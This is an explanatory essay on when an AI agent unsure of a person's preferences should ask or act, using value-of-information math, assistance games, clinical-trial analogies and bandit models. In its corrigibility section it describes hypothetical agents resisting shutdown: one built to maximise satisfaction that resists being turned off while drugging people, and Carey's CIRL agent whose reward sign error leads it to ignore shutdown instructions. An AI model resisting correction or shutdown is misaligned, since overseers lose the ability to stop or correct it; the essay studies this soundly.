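# When an AI agent unsure of people's values should stop asking and act, and how its remaining horizon decides this

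## The agent, the human and the price of a question

An AI agent working for someone usually doesn't know exactly what that person wants. It can ask, which takes the person's time, or act on a guess that may be wrong. How much it should ask depends on how unsure it is, how much harm a mistake would do and how much time a question takes. Asking is also more useful when the agent has many decisions left, because one answer can guide every later decision that depends on the same preference. Most of the theory for weighing these factors comes from twentieth-century statistics and decision theory. AI safety researchers have taken it up because a similar calculation bears on whether a machine has reason to let people correct it.

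Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, start from the request "book a flight to London", which leaves out the budget, the departure time and how the traveller feels about layovers. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, imagine an agent that spends 30 actions building a table for a quarterly report before it finds out that the user meant fiscal quarters. They also gave three models office tasks with missing details. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of its sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23%, and Gemini 3 Flash in none. This wide spread on the same tasks suggests that the models, all since replaced by newer ones, followed no common rule about when a question is worth asking.

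### What the agent does not know

The usual formal model is the assistance game. *AssistanceZero* (2025) describes it as a game in which a human and an assistant act in the same environment and share one reward function, but the function contains parameters, written θ, that only the human knows. The assistant must maximise this reward without knowing θ, so it assigns a probability to each value θ might take. These probabilities are its belief, and it revises them as it observes what the human does and says. The belief represents the assistant's value uncertainty, meaning its uncertainty about how good an outcome is for the people it serves. This differs from ordinary factual uncertainty, since an assistant may know that a flight will be late without knowing whether the traveller would mind, which depends on θ.

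*AssistanceZero* reports that earlier experiments with assistance games mostly used around ten possible goals θ or fewer, while its own environment has about 10^400.

To choose between actions under such a belief, the agent computes each action's expected value by multiplying what the action would be worth under each possible θ by the probability of that θ, then adding the results. Its uncertainty about θ affects what it does only if there is some way for it to learn more about θ. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) point out in *The Off-Switch Game* that an agent with no way to learn more can replace the whole distribution over reward functions with its average and behave exactly as before. For example, an agent that is unsure whether an action is worth +10 or −10, and cannot find out, acts just like one that is certain the action is worth the average.

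All of this assumes that θ exists. *The Specification Trap* (2025) objects that not knowing which utility function a human has is different from not knowing whether she has one at all. If some human values have no common scale, as the philosopher Isaiah Berlin held, there is no true utility function for the agent to estimate. I think the objection is serious for any agent that tries to learn all of someone's values. It is weaker for narrow choices like layovers, where people can usually say which of two options they prefer, which is all the calculations below need.

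### Ask, defer, try or act

A query is a question to a human about values or preferences. After the human answers, the agent revises its belief and decides for itself what to do. A query usually has a cost, which covers the human's time and attention and any delay. The cost has to be in the same units as the outcomes so that one can be subtracted from the other. How much the agent learns from an answer depends on how the person tends to answer, and it learns nothing from a "yes" if the person says yes to everything. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), the robot's change of belief depends on the human's whole policy, which includes what she would have done under every other θ as well as what she did.

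Deference means letting a human's verdict decide whether an action goes ahead. "The Off-Switch Game", by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, models this with a robot that can announce an action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off. A query can look the same from outside, since in both cases the agent says what it has in mind and the human replies. But an agent that disagrees with the reply can overrule it after a query, though not after deferring.

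The agent can also learn by trial and error. It acts, then repeats the action more or less often depending on how the human reacts. This avoids interrupting the human with questions, but the human bears the consequences of failed attempts.

The agent can instead act on its best guess, choosing the action with the highest expected value under its current belief. Doing nothing counts as an action, so an agent that expects every other action to do more harm than good will do nothing.

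### How far ahead the agent looks

The decision horizon is the number of decisions the agent still expects to make. The consequence horizon is how long the effects of a decision matter, which can be much longer. Suppose an agent's last task before its owner retires it is to decide whether to delete an old archive. Its decision horizon is one, but the owner may live with the result for years. The decision horizon limits how many decisions an answer can improve, while the consequence horizon affects how much harm a mistake does.

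Many models also discount future value. They multiply it by a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, once for each step it lies ahead, so 10 units two steps from now count as 10γ² today. A benefit of one unit at every step forever, starting now, has a discounted total of 1 + γ + γ² + …, which equals 1/(1 − γ) for any γ below 1. This total is the effective horizon. With γ = 0.9, the endless stream of benefits is worth as much as ten undiscounted steps, and with γ = 0.99, as much as a hundred.

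### What an answer is worth

The value of information is the expected value of deciding after an observation minus the expected value of deciding now, before anyone subtracts the observation's cost. Write b for the agent's belief and V(b) for the expected value of the best action under that belief. For a question q with possible answers y, each with probability p(y),

VoI(q) = Σ p(y) · V(b after y) − V(b),

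where the sum runs over the answers. Dong and colleagues use this formula to decide when a language-model agent should stop asking. At each turn the agent estimates VoI(q) − c for every candidate question, where c is the cost per question. It asks the question with the highest result if that result is positive, and otherwise it commits to an action. Subtracting c at the end like this is legitimate only if the cost of asking and the value of the outcome simply add. That is the case to which Raiffa and Schlaifer, in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory*, the 1961 book that Dong and colleagues cite for the idea, devoted a whole part.

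Suppose an agent can take an action on a human's behalf, and we measure value in minutes of her time. There is a 0.7 probability that she wants the action, in which case it saves her 10 minutes (+10), and a 0.3 probability that she doesn't, in which case it wastes 10 (−10). The agent can also choose a safe default worth 0, or ask her to explain what she wants, which takes her 12 minutes. Her preference stays the same from one decision to the next, and in the basic version the agent learns nothing about it from acting.

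| Course of action | She wants it (0.7) | She does not (0.3) | Expected value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Act now | +10 | −10 | 4 |
| Safe default | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ask, then act only on a "yes" (cost left out) | +10 | 0 | 7 |
| Ask, then act only on a "yes" (cost of 12 included) | −2 | −12 | −5 |

Acting now is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4. With a perfect answer, the agent acts in the 70% of cases where she wants it to and takes the default in the rest, which is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7. The answer is therefore worth 7 − 4 = 3, all of it from the 30% of cases where it prevents a loss of 10. For a single decision, asking would lose 12 to gain 3, so the agent does better to act, even though it will be wrong three times in ten.

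An agent with a confidence threshold, such as one that asks whenever it is less than 90% sure, would ask here, but such a threshold ignores the stakes. If both payoffs were ten times larger, the agent would be just as unsure, but the answer would be worth 30, enough to justify asking immediately. Dong and colleagues used the same contrast in one of their tests, where a correct guess at an animal earned 1 unit and a correct medical diagnosis earned 10.

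A question is worth less when the answer may be wrong. If the human's reply is right 90% of the time, whichever way her preference really goes, the same arithmetic gives a value of 2 instead of 3. The value falls to 1 at 80% and to 0 at 70%. At 70%, a "no" still lowers the agent's probability that she wants the action, but only to one half. Acting then has an expected value of 0 and the default is no better, so the reply gives the agent no reason to do anything different.

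### Why free information cannot hurt an ideal agent

The value of the answer was never negative in these cases, and for an ideal agent it never is. I. J. Good proved this in his 1967 note "On the Principle of Total Evidence", which shows that if making an observation doesn't itself reduce the agent's utility, the expected value of observing before choosing is at least as high as that of choosing straight away. Good was answering the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who had asked why anyone should prefer a probability based on more evidence to one based on less. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) traces the result's earlier history through an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey, a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson, and Leonard Savage's 1954 book on the foundations of statistics.

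The proof compares deciding now with waiting for the answer. An agent that decides now must pick one action before knowing the answer, so it gets the maximum of an average. An agent that waits can pick the best action for each answer, so it gets the average of the maxima. The average of the maxima is never smaller, because the waiting agent could always ignore the answer and take the action it would have chosen anyway. It is strictly larger unless one action is best whatever the answer. In the example it is strictly larger, because acting is better after "yes" and the default is better after "no".

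In *The Value of Knowledge*, Skyrms states the proof's assumptions. Making the observation must not change the thing observed. His counterexample is an Abbott and Costello routine in which Costello makes sure a match is dry by lighting it. The agent must also be certain that it will revise its belief correctly after hearing the answer and then choose the best action. Skyrms imagines a compulsive loser who draws the right conclusion from the evidence and then picks the worst option. The theorem also assumes Savage's version of decision theory. It fails in evidential decision theory, which rates an act partly by what the act is evidence for, so an agent may refuse to look at something because looking would itself be bad news.

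In *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, Schwarz argues that these repairs are not enough and that the conclusion is false as usually stated. In one of his cases, you are choosing between a crime novel and a biography, and someone offers to tell you first who the villain is, which you would rather not know. One can reply that the information was never free, because learning it spoils the suspense. This seems the practical way to treat such cases for an agent serving a human. Asking someone whether she would enjoy a surprise party gives away some of the surprise, even if she answers in a second.

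For AI agents, the assumption more likely to fail is that they update correctly. Dong and colleagues feed the question and a possible answer back into the language model and prompt it to estimate the probabilities again, rather than computing the new belief by Bayes' rule from a fixed model of how people answer. That may work well, but the theorem doesn't cover an agent that misreads the answers it gets, and such an agent can end up worse off for having asked.

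### Asking is only part of corrigibility

Corrigibility is a disposition to accept correction and shutdown. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) gave the term its usual meaning. A corrigible agent tolerates or helps its programmers' attempts to change it or turn it off, does not manipulate or deceive them, tends to repair safety measures that break, and preserves their ability to correct it as it builds new systems or modifies itself. Later papers stress different parts of this definition. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) requires the agent to follow a human overseer's instructions without inappropriately influencing the overseer. *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) calls for goals that allow changes people request through designated channels. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) considers only shutdown and doubts that existing arguments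 show it would be hard to secure in the catastrophic cases people worry about most.

An agent that asks good questions might have none of these properties. It chooses when to ask, based on whether it expects the answer to be worth the price, but a correction comes from the human, often when the agent sees no need for one. In the example above, the agent is right not to ask before a single decision, but it would be badly wrong to carry on if the human told it to stop.

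Uncertainty about values also does not, by itself, align an agent's goals with people's. Soares and colleagues describe an agent that is built to maximise people's internal satisfaction and has to learn what satisfies them. It would have good reason to find out whether opiates or stimulants work better, but it would still resist anyone who tried to turn it off to stop it drugging people. The programmers made their mistake in how they told the agent to learn, and no answer to the agent's questions will correct that.

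Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, gives a numerical example. CIRL, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is another name for the assistance game. Carey's agent has the right prior over θ and learns from the human's instructions, but with probability 0.1 its reward function contains a sign error. The faulty version rates carrying on as good whatever θ is, so it ignores an instruction to shut down. Carrying on is disastrous in half of those cases, or 5% of all games, and the human then loses 50. Averaged over all games, that is a loss of 2.5. She can never gain more than 2 in a game, so no way of instructing the agent gives her a positive expected result. When Carey instead hard-coded the agent to obey the shutdown instruction, the human could get 0.9 on average, though only while the agent had no way around the shutdown button.

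Some designers have responded by making deference one of several requirements. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) gives an agent five separate objectives in strict order of priority: deferring to people, preserving their access to the off switch, telling the truth, limiting its side effects, and doing the task.

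## How many remaining decisions make one question worthwhile

In the running example, an answer takes 12 minutes to get and is worth only 3 minutes for a single decision. But the human's preference stays the same from one decision to the next, so one answer can guide all of them. If N decisions remain, counting the present one, the answer is worth 3N minutes in total and still takes only 12 to get. The agent should therefore ask if 3N is more than 12, which means five or more decisions remain, and act if three or fewer remain. If exactly four remain, asking and acting are equally good.

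In general, if an answer is worth v for each of N similar decisions and costs c, the agent should ask when

N × v > c, or equivalently N > c/v.

The rule assumes that the agent remembers the answer, that a minute saved later counts as much as a minute saved now, and that the agent learns nothing about her preference by acting.

Under these assumptions the agent should ask before its first decision or not at all. With ten decisions left, asking immediately gains 30 − 12 = 18. If the agent acts twice and then asks, only eight decisions benefit and the gain falls to 12. *Active Reinforcement Learning* (Krueger, Evans and colleagues, 2020) makes the same point about agents that see an action's reward only if they accept a penalty. An agent that declines reaches the next step knowing no more than before and with fewer steps left, so seeing the reward can only have become less valuable. It should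 therefore keep declining unless something new turns up, such as a batch of extra work.

### How stakes, confidence and cost move the threshold

Let p be the probability that the human wants the action, g the gain from acting if she does, and ℓ the loss from acting if she doesn't. If the agent would otherwise act, a perfect answer changes its choice only when the answer is "no", so the expected gain from the answer is v = (1 − p)ℓ. If the agent would otherwise take the safe default, the answer changes its choice only when it is "yes", so v = pg.

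| Change to the example | Value per decision (v) | Break-even (c/v) | Fewest decisions for which asking pays |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Agent only 50% sure she wants it | 5 | 2.4 | 3 |
| Agent 90% sure | 1 | 12 | 13 |
| Agent 99% sure | 0.1 | 120 | 121 |
| Both payoffs ten times larger | 30 | 0.4 | 1 |
| Question takes 3 minutes | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Question takes an hour | 3 | 20 | 21 |

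Doubling the stakes halves the threshold, and so does halving the burden of asking. Going from 90% to 99% sure cuts the agent's doubt to a tenth, which makes the threshold ten times higher. The gain g doesn't appear in the formula for an agent that already means to act. If the action saved the human 20 minutes instead of 10, such an agent would have no more reason to ask, because the answer would still only prevent the same loss. A less reliable answer raises the threshold. If the reply is right 90% of the time, v is 2 and the agent needs seven decisions.

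Medical statisticians make a similar calculation when they decide whether to run a clinical trial. The trial corresponds to the question, and N is the number of patients whose treatment will depend on the result. Pearce, Hee and colleagues (2018), in *Value of information methods to design a clinical trial*, worked through a comparison of two treatments for severe haemophilia A. They assumed 200 new patients a year for 20 years, so N was 4,000, and a trial that cost $1 million to set up plus $5,000 per participant. The best trial had 46 participants and an expected value of $141 million. A conventional design, which does not depend on N, had 268 participants and an expected value of $109 million. If N is 3,000 and nothing else changes, the best choice under their formula is to run no trial and prescribe the treatment that already looks better, because too few patients would benefit to repay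 the trial's cost.

### What counts as a remaining decision

A future decision belongs in N only if some possible answer would change what the agent does. If a traveller's employer pays only for the cheapest fare, her feelings about layovers won't affect any booking, however many trips she takes. Krueger and colleagues give the starting position in chess as an example of a state that isn't worth asking about. Every game passes through it whatever the player does, so learning its reward can't improve anyone's play. One of their algorithms sets the number of times to query each state and action at

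k × E × VoI / c,

where E is the number of episodes left, VoI is the estimated value of knowing the reward there and k is a setting for how eager the agent is to ask. Apart from k, this is the ratio of Nv to c. They use it to decide how many observations to buy, since a single observed reward may be misleading.

Later decisions often only partly resemble the present one. Suppose that with probability r a later decision depends on the same preference, and that otherwise it depends on a separate one, which again has a 0.7 chance of favouring the action. If she answers "yes", the agent takes the action in the later decision, as it would have without asking. If she answers "no", the probability that she wants the action there is 0.7(1 − r), and the agent changes course only if this is below one half, which requires r to be above 2/7 (about 0.29). Above that threshold, the answer is worth 4.2r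 − 1.2 for the later decision.

This value falls faster than the resemblance r. It is 3 when r = 1, 2.16 when r = 0.8, 0.9 when r = 0.5, and 0 when r = 0.25. The agent should add up these values and compare the total with c. Ten later decisions with r = 0.5 contribute 9 and the present decision contributes 3, which is just enough to match c = 12. An agent that counted all eleven decisions at full value would get 33 and ask far too readily.

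The agent can sometimes raise the total by asking a broader question. Asking "Do you mind layovers?" instead of "Do you want this flight?" gives the agent information relevant to every trip rather than just one. But people may answer a general question less accurately than one about a specific case, which lowers v.

### Uncertain end dates

An agent rarely knows exactly how many decisions it has left. The net gain from a single question is Nv − c, where N is the number of decisions left, v is how much the answer improves each one, and c is the loss from asking. Because this gain is linear in N, the agent can use the expected number of decisions in place of N. The expected number can be very different from the most likely one. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the present decision is the last and a 10% chance that 50 remain. The expected number is 5.9, so if c is between v and 5.9v, the agent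 should ask, even though there is a 90% chance that the question will turn out to be a net loss.

If the agent has the same probability λ of continuing after every decision, it can expect to make 1/(1 − λ) decisions, including the present one. Stallard, Miller and colleagues (2016) use this formula in *Determination of the optimal sample size for a clinical trial* for the number of patients a trial will serve when a new treatment could arrive at any time and make its result obsolete. The formula for the effective horizon is the same, with the discount factor in place of λ. In the running example, the agent must expect to make four decisions for asking to break even, so it should ask if its chance of being switched off or reassigned after each decision is less than one in four.

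The human's preference may also change before the agent's work ends. If the agent has an 85% chance of continuing after each decision, it expects to make about 6.7 decisions, which is enough to justify asking. If her preference also has an 85% chance of staying the same at each step, the chance that her answer stays useful from one decision to the next is 0.85 × 0.85, or about 0.72. The answer will then guide about 3.6 decisions on average, so the agent should act without asking.

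Vervaart (2024), in *Calculating the Expected Net Benefit of Sampling for Survival Data*, describes how health economists handle the same problem. They multiply a study's value per patient by the number of patients it will affect over a "decision relevance horizon", then subtract the study's cost. New technologies and large price cuts can end that horizon while many patients remain. Analysts have typically assumed 5 to 15 years, and Vervaart recommends testing how much the result depends on the choice. He also subtracts from the horizon the delay between the end of a study and a change in prescribing. An agent should likewise leave out any decision it must make before the human replies. If six decisions remain and two are due before she replies, her answer can inform the other four, and asking only breaks even.

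### An agent that forgets

Suppose an agent will make 20 decisions for the same person that all depend on the same preference. If it remembers her answer, it asks once and gains 60 − 12 = 48. If it forgets her answer between sessions and each session contains five decisions, asking is still worthwhile in every session, but she answers the same question four times and the total gain falls to 12. If each session contains only two decisions, asking is never worthwhile and the gain is zero.

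A file of notes kept across sessions would restore the full 48, provided the agent reads and trusts it in later sessions. But with two decisions per session, asking in the first session yields a benefit of only 6 within that session and causes the full loss of 12. If the agent counts only that session's decisions, it won't ask, and the file will stay empty. The agent therefore also has to include decisions from later sessions in N. The same applies to copies of an agent that run side by side and share a record.

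### Why short-lived agents leave options untried

Economists and computer scientists have studied this problem mainly for people. Someone choosing a restaurant reads the reviews, picks the place that looks best and perhaps adds a review. Trying an unknown restaurant would help later diners, but she would risk a bad meal. *Bandit Social Learning* (Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues, 2023) models this as a bandit problem, a repeated choice among options, or "arms", whose average rewards nobody knows in advance. Agents arrive one at a time, see earlier agents' choices and rewards, choose an arm, receive a reward and leave. Since each agent cares only about its own reward, the group behaves like the "greedy" algorithm, which always picks the arm that currently looks best.

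Suppose a series of agents each write one report for the same office. The usual layout saves the reader 4 minutes. A new layout is equally likely to save 10 minutes or waste 4, so its expected saving is 3 minutes, and one trial would show which it does. The first agent has only one report to write, so it picks the usual layout. Each later agent sees the same record and does the same, and over 1,000 reports they save 4,000 minutes. If the first agent had tried the new layout and the rest had used whichever proved better, the expected total would have been 6,996 minutes. The trial would save 1 minute less on average than the usual layout, but it would add an expected 3 minutes to the saving on every later report. Each agent skips the trial because it has no later reports of its own.

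Slivkins (2024) gives the general version of this example in *Exploration and Persuasion*, along with a theorem for the case where rewards vary randomly. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the probability that the agents never try the second arm is at least the initial gap between the two arms' expected rewards. With expected rewards of 0.7 and 0.5, that probability is at least 20%, even with infinitely many agents.

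The proof uses the group's current estimate of how much better the first arm is than the second. A rational estimate has no predictable drift, so its average stays equal to its starting value, even if it is measured when an agent first tries the second arm, or at the end if none does. An agent tries the second arm only when the estimate has fallen to zero or below, so these cases add nothing positive to the average. The cases where no agent tries it must therefore contribute at least the starting value. Since the estimate can't exceed 1, the probability that no agent ever tries the second arm is at least that starting value.

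Never trying the second arm does harm only if that arm is better, which the agents can't tell. Under fairly mild conditions, there is a fixed chance that they ignore the better arm for good. Their expected regret, the value they lose compared with always choosing the best arm, then grows in proportion to the number of agents, while good bandit algorithms keep it to roughly the logarithm of that number. Banihashem and colleagues show in their 2023 paper that extra data at the start helps only slowly when two arms are close, because the chance of permanently ignoring the better one falls no faster than one over the square root of the number of initial samples per arm.

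Greedy agents do learn in some settings. Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025), in *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, identified exactly when, for problems with finitely many possible reward patterns. The agents succeed if learning any inferior arm's true average reveals that it is inferior. This holds, for example, when two arms' averages add up to a known number. Otherwise there is a "decoy", an inferior arm whose true average is what it would be if the arm were the best, and the agents can get stuck on it forever.

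Variety among users can also replace deliberate exploration. If different options look best for different users, greedy agents will try many options just by choosing what looks best for each user. The results carry over from one user to another if a common formula links users' features to rewards. Slivkins and colleagues find that greedy agents succeed when this formula is linear and the users are diverse enough, but fail in almost all cases when the only known link is that similar users and options give similar rewards. A fleet of assistants with varied users might therefore learn well without deliberately exploring, but this depends on how well one user's preferences predict another's.

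### Agents with several decisions each

In the report example, giving each agent two reports would solve the problem. The first agent would try the new layout on its first report, losing 1 minute on average, and gain 3 minutes on the second. But Banihashem, Collina and Slivkins (2026), in *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes*, proved that even if every agent explores a little for its own benefit, these small efforts do not in general add up.

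In this model, each agent makes m decisions in a row, where m is at least two, and then a new agent takes over with the full record. For each decision, the agent either tries one of two arms, at a small cost, or skips the turn. Each try succeeds or fails. The agent plans its m decisions optimally for itself, so it explores early if it can benefit from the knowledge before it leaves. The theorem is that for any fixed m, if the cost of a try is small enough, there is a positive probability that the second arm is better by a definite margin and yet the agents hardly ever try it. If the agents initially consider every success rate for the second arm equally likely, then in this failure the endless line of agents tries that arm at most m times in total. Expected regret again grows in proportion to time.

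Suppose each agent has five tasks and the first arm is known to succeed 60% of the time. If the second arm fails on its first three tries, the group's estimate of its success rate drops to 20%. Even if a new agent then tried the second arm and had four successes in a row, the estimate would rise only to 5/9, or about 56%, and the first arm would still be the better choice for the one remaining task. The agent therefore has no reason to try the second arm. Its successor has the same record and the same number of tasks, so it also stays with the first arm. If the second arm really succeeds 70% of the time, it has a 2.7% chance of failing its first three tries, and agents may give up on it even sooner.

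The result holds whether an agent cares about its total reward, its best single result or its worst. There are exceptions when there is no penalty for trying an arm and agents can't skip turns. In that case, an agent that needs only one success and gets it on its first try has no reason to prefer either arm for its remaining turns. If it picks at random, it explores by accident, and the group eventually learns which arm is better.

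Longer episodes probably help a lot in practice. In the example, the same argument would rule out trying the second arm for an agent with 20 tasks only after 13 straight failures, which have a probability of less than one in a million. Banihashem, Collina and Slivkins prove a lower bound on the failure rate that also shrinks exponentially as m grows, but they leave open how the true rate changes. Agents that never leave can't all get permanently stuck this way, because each could eventually find the best arm alone, but they still explore too little when they can wait for others to do it.

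### Remedies and what they cost

The most direct remedy is for each agent to count every decision that its question or trial will inform, whoever makes it. The agent writing the first report would then weigh a loss of 1 against a gain of 3 × 999 and try the new layout. Stallard and colleagues take this approach to clinical trials, including in N future patients whom the trial's doctors will never meet, although they note that few real trials have used it. It should be easier to arrange for software agents with a single operator, who can tell them what to count.

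This remedy puts the burden on whoever the agent is serving when it asks. Suppose five people share a preference and each has one decision to make. If the agent asks one of them and uses the answer for all five, the group gains 15 − 12 = 3, but the person who answered loses 12 − 3 = 9. Slivkins, Xu and Zuo mention this unfairness as one reason companies may prefer systems that never explore.

Copies that run at the same time also need to coordinate. Suppose 100 copies each have one decision to make for the same person, and each calculates that an answer is worth 300 to all the copies combined. If they all ask, they take up 1,200 minutes of her time to gain 300. One copy should ask while the others wait, which requires a way to choose that copy and works only if the other tasks can be delayed.

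Only some of the agents need to explore. Banihashem and colleagues (2023) study a population with a small random share of optimists, who judge each arm by the highest value reasonably consistent with its record. The optimists keep trying the better arm until its record is good enough for everyone else to choose it. If they are optimistic enough, with a margin that grows with the logarithm of the number of agents, even a small fixed share of them brings regret down to the rate of a good bandit algorithm. With a smaller share, the other agents choose badly for longer. If the degree of optimism is fixed and moderate, some chance of permanent failure remains.

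An operator can also reward agents for exploring. In the running example, an agent with one decision left loses 9 by asking, so a bonus slightly above 9 would lead it to ask. The bonus is worth offering if at least four other decisions use the answer. *Incentivizing Exploration with Heterogeneous Value of Money* (2015) studies such payments for people who value money differently. *Recommendation Systems and Self Motivated Users* (2018) warns that paying people to try unpromising options can be expensive, and proposes a scheme that works on an arbitrarily small budget but needs a larger population as the budget shrinks. With AI agents, the more obvious danger is that a flat bonus per question encourages them to ask things already on record. The bonus would have to depend on how many later decisions the answer is likely to improve.

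Slivkins discusses how an operator can get agents to test options when it can advise them but not pay or command them. Agents that see the whole record behave greedily, so the operator keeps the record private and only recommends an option. It usually recommends the one that looks best, and occasionally one that needs testing. An agent can't tell which kind of recommendation it has received, and if tests are rare enough, following the advice is still its best choice. The scheme works only if the private record could really have favoured the option under test and the agents trust the operator to keep to its policy. Someone who relies on such an agent also can't find out whether a recommendation was meant to help her or to gather information for others.

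## When to stop a series of questions

People sometimes give wrong answers. They misread a question, reply in a hurry or haven't thought about the matter before. In the running example, the agent is 70% sure that the human wants an action, which saves her 10 minutes if she does and wastes 10 if she doesn't, and a question takes her 12 minutes. Suppose her answer is right with probability q, whatever her preference. If the agent takes the safe default after a "no", it avoids a loss of 10 when she really doesn't want the action (probability 0.3q) and gives up a gain of 10 when she does (probability 0.7(1 − q)). The answer therefore improves each decision by

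10 × [0.3q − 0.7(1 − q)] = 10(q − 0.7)

minutes on average. At 80% that is the 1 minute found earlier, so a single question needs more than 12 remaining decisions to pay for itself, and at 70% or below one answer is worth nothing. When the possible gain and loss are equal, as here, a single answer can change what an agent does only if the answer is more reliable than the agent is confident.

The agent also needs a fairly accurate estimate of how reliable her answers are. Suppose it believes she is right 80% of the time, but the true figure is 65%. It will switch to the default after a "no", and each decision will then be worth 3.5 minutes on average, compared with 4 if it had acted without asking. She will also have spent 12 minutes answering.

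### Why looking one question ahead stops too early

Now suppose the agent knows that her answers are right 65% of the time. A "yes" raises its confidence from 70% to 81%, and a "no" lowers it to 56%. It acts in both cases, so a single answer is worth nothing, however many decisions remain. An agent that considers only its next question will therefore never ask.

Two "no" answers in a row lower the agent's confidence that she wants the action to 40%, which is low enough for it to take the default instead. The probability that she doesn't want the action and says "no" twice is 0.127, and the probability that she does want it and says "no" twice is 0.086. Taking the default after two "no" answers therefore gains 10 × (0.127 − 0.086) = 0.41 minutes per decision. The agent can do better by deciding after each answer whether to ask again.

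| Plan when answers are right 65% of the time | Average minutes spent answering | Gain per decision | Fewest decisions for which it pays |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ask once | 12 | 0 | Never pays |
| Ask twice, whatever she says first | 24 | 0.41 | 59 |
| Ask again only after a "no" | 17.3 | 0.41 | 43 |
| Ask until "yes" leads by one or "no" leads by three | 31.4 | 0.96 | 33 |

With fewer than 33 decisions left, no plan gains more time than she spends answering questions. With 100 decisions left, the plan in the last row gains about 65 minutes after subtracting her answering time, and a longer series of questions would gain more.

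An agent that looks only one question ahead can also fail to ask when it should, even if a single answer has some value. If her answers are right 80% of the time, this agent asks only when it has at least 13 decisions left. Another agent might plan to ask again after a "no" and take the default only after a second "no". This plan gains 1.64 minutes per decision and takes up 16.6 minutes of her time on average, so it is worthwhile with 11 or more decisions left.

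These figures are calculated as if her errors were independent. But someone who has misunderstood a question will probably misunderstand it again, and if she always repeats her first answer, the agent learns nothing by asking twice. To get gains close to those in the table, the agent would have to vary the question, perhaps by describing a concrete case or showing her a draft.

### Working backwards from the last decision

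The general method is backward induction, which starts from the end of the agent's work and moves towards the present. As before, b is the agent's belief and V(b) the value of its best action for one decision. Let n be the number of decisions left and W(b, n) the expected value of all of them if the agent asks and acts as well as possible. Then W(b, 0) = 0 and

W(b, n) = max{ V(b) + W(b, n − 1), −c + Σ p(y) · W(b after y, n) }.

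The left-hand option is to act now, which uses up one decision. The right-hand option is to lose c to get an answer y, then revise the belief with n decisions still to make. The agent calculates W for one remaining decision at every belief it might hold, then for two, and so on. Because a question leaves n unchanged, the agent must also set a generous limit on the number of questions. An agent that looks only one question ahead replaces W(b after y, n) with n × V(b after y), which assumes that it will never ask again after this answer.

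Since n is part of the state, the right choice can differ between two agents with the same belief. If her answers are right 65% of the time and the agent is 70% sure that she wants the action, it should ask with 33 decisions left and act with 32. With 33 left, the plan in the table has it stop asking once its confidence rises to 81% or falls to 27%. *Congestion-Aware Adaptive Routing for LLM Classification* (2026) proves that the best policy also has an upper and a lower stopping point for a system that pays for noisy labels from language models. Raising the price of a query can only widen the range of beliefs at which the system should stop.

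### Paying to see the result of each action

Krueger and colleagues, who first presented their work at a workshop in 2016, also studied paid rewards as a bandit problem. In each of n rounds, the agent chooses one of K arms and receives a random reward, which counts towards its total even if the agent doesn't see it. The agent can observe the reward for a price c. Regret includes both the prices paid and the reward lost by choosing inferior arms. A human who grades an assistant's work only on request creates this kind of problem, since the quality of the work affects her whether or not she grades it.

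Standard bandit algorithms don't work here. Many of them act as if an optimistic or randomly drawn guess about the rewards were true. If it were, there would be nothing to learn and observing would only reduce the total reward, so these algorithms never choose to observe. Greedy lookahead fails because, as explained above, one more observation usually doesn't change which arm looks best. Backward induction gives the exact answer for success-or-failure rewards, but with n rounds and K arms, the number of situations it must consider grows as n to the power 2K. For 10,000 rounds, that is about 10¹⁶ with two arms and 10⁴⁸ with six.

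Regret also grows faster with the horizon n when each observation adds a fixed amount c to the agent's loss. Suppose two arms differ by Δ in average reward. Telling them apart takes roughly 1/Δ² observations, which add c/Δ² to the loss, while committing to the wrong arm loses nΔ. A large gap takes few observations to detect, and a tiny gap makes a wrong choice nearly harmless, so the worst gap is in between, where the two losses are equal. That gap is Δ = (c/n)^(1/3), and the loss is then about c^(1/3) × n^(2/3). If c is zero, learning reduces reward only when the agent plays the worse arm, which loses about 1/Δ in total. The worst gap is then n^(−1/2), and the loss is about n^(1/2).

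For 10,000 rounds and rewards between 0 and 1, the same reasoning gives these rough figures, which ignore constant factors:

| Price per observation | Hardest gap between arms | Observations needed to tell them apart | Loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Free | 0.01 | 10,000 | 100 |
| 2 | 0.058 | 290 | 585 |
| 50 | 0.17 | 34 | 1,710 |

When each observation carries a positive penalty c, the number of observations in this hardest case grows as (n/c)^(2/3), where n is the number of decisions ahead. An agent with eight times as many decisions ahead should therefore make about four times as many observations, or about half as many per decision. Tucker, Biddulph and colleagues, in *Bandits with Costly Reward Observations* (2023), proved that no algorithm can improve on a regret of c^(1/3) × n^(2/3) in the worst case, apart from constant factors.

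The situation can also vary from round to round. *Best-of-Both Worlds for linear contextual bandits with paid observations* (2025) treats each of d unrelated kinds of situation as a separate bandit with its own share of the rounds, which raises the lower bound on worst-case loss by a factor of d^(1/3). If an assistant's work splits into eight kinds of task that reveal nothing about each other, its worst-case loss roughly doubles.

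### A rule that prices a whole run of questions

Since exact planning is out of reach for all but small problems, Krueger and colleagues proposed a shortcut, which they call the mind-changing cost heuristic. The agent estimates m, the number of observations in a row it would take for the second-best arm to draw level with the best. It also estimates L, the total it expects to lose over the remaining rounds if it commits to the current favourite now. It pays for an observation only if

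c × m < α × L,

where α is a setting for how eager the agent is to ask. Otherwise it commits to the favourite for good. The remaining horizon comes in through L, which shrinks as the rounds run out. Because the rule compares L with the price of enough observations to change the agent's mind, it avoids the trap of giving up when one observation is too few.

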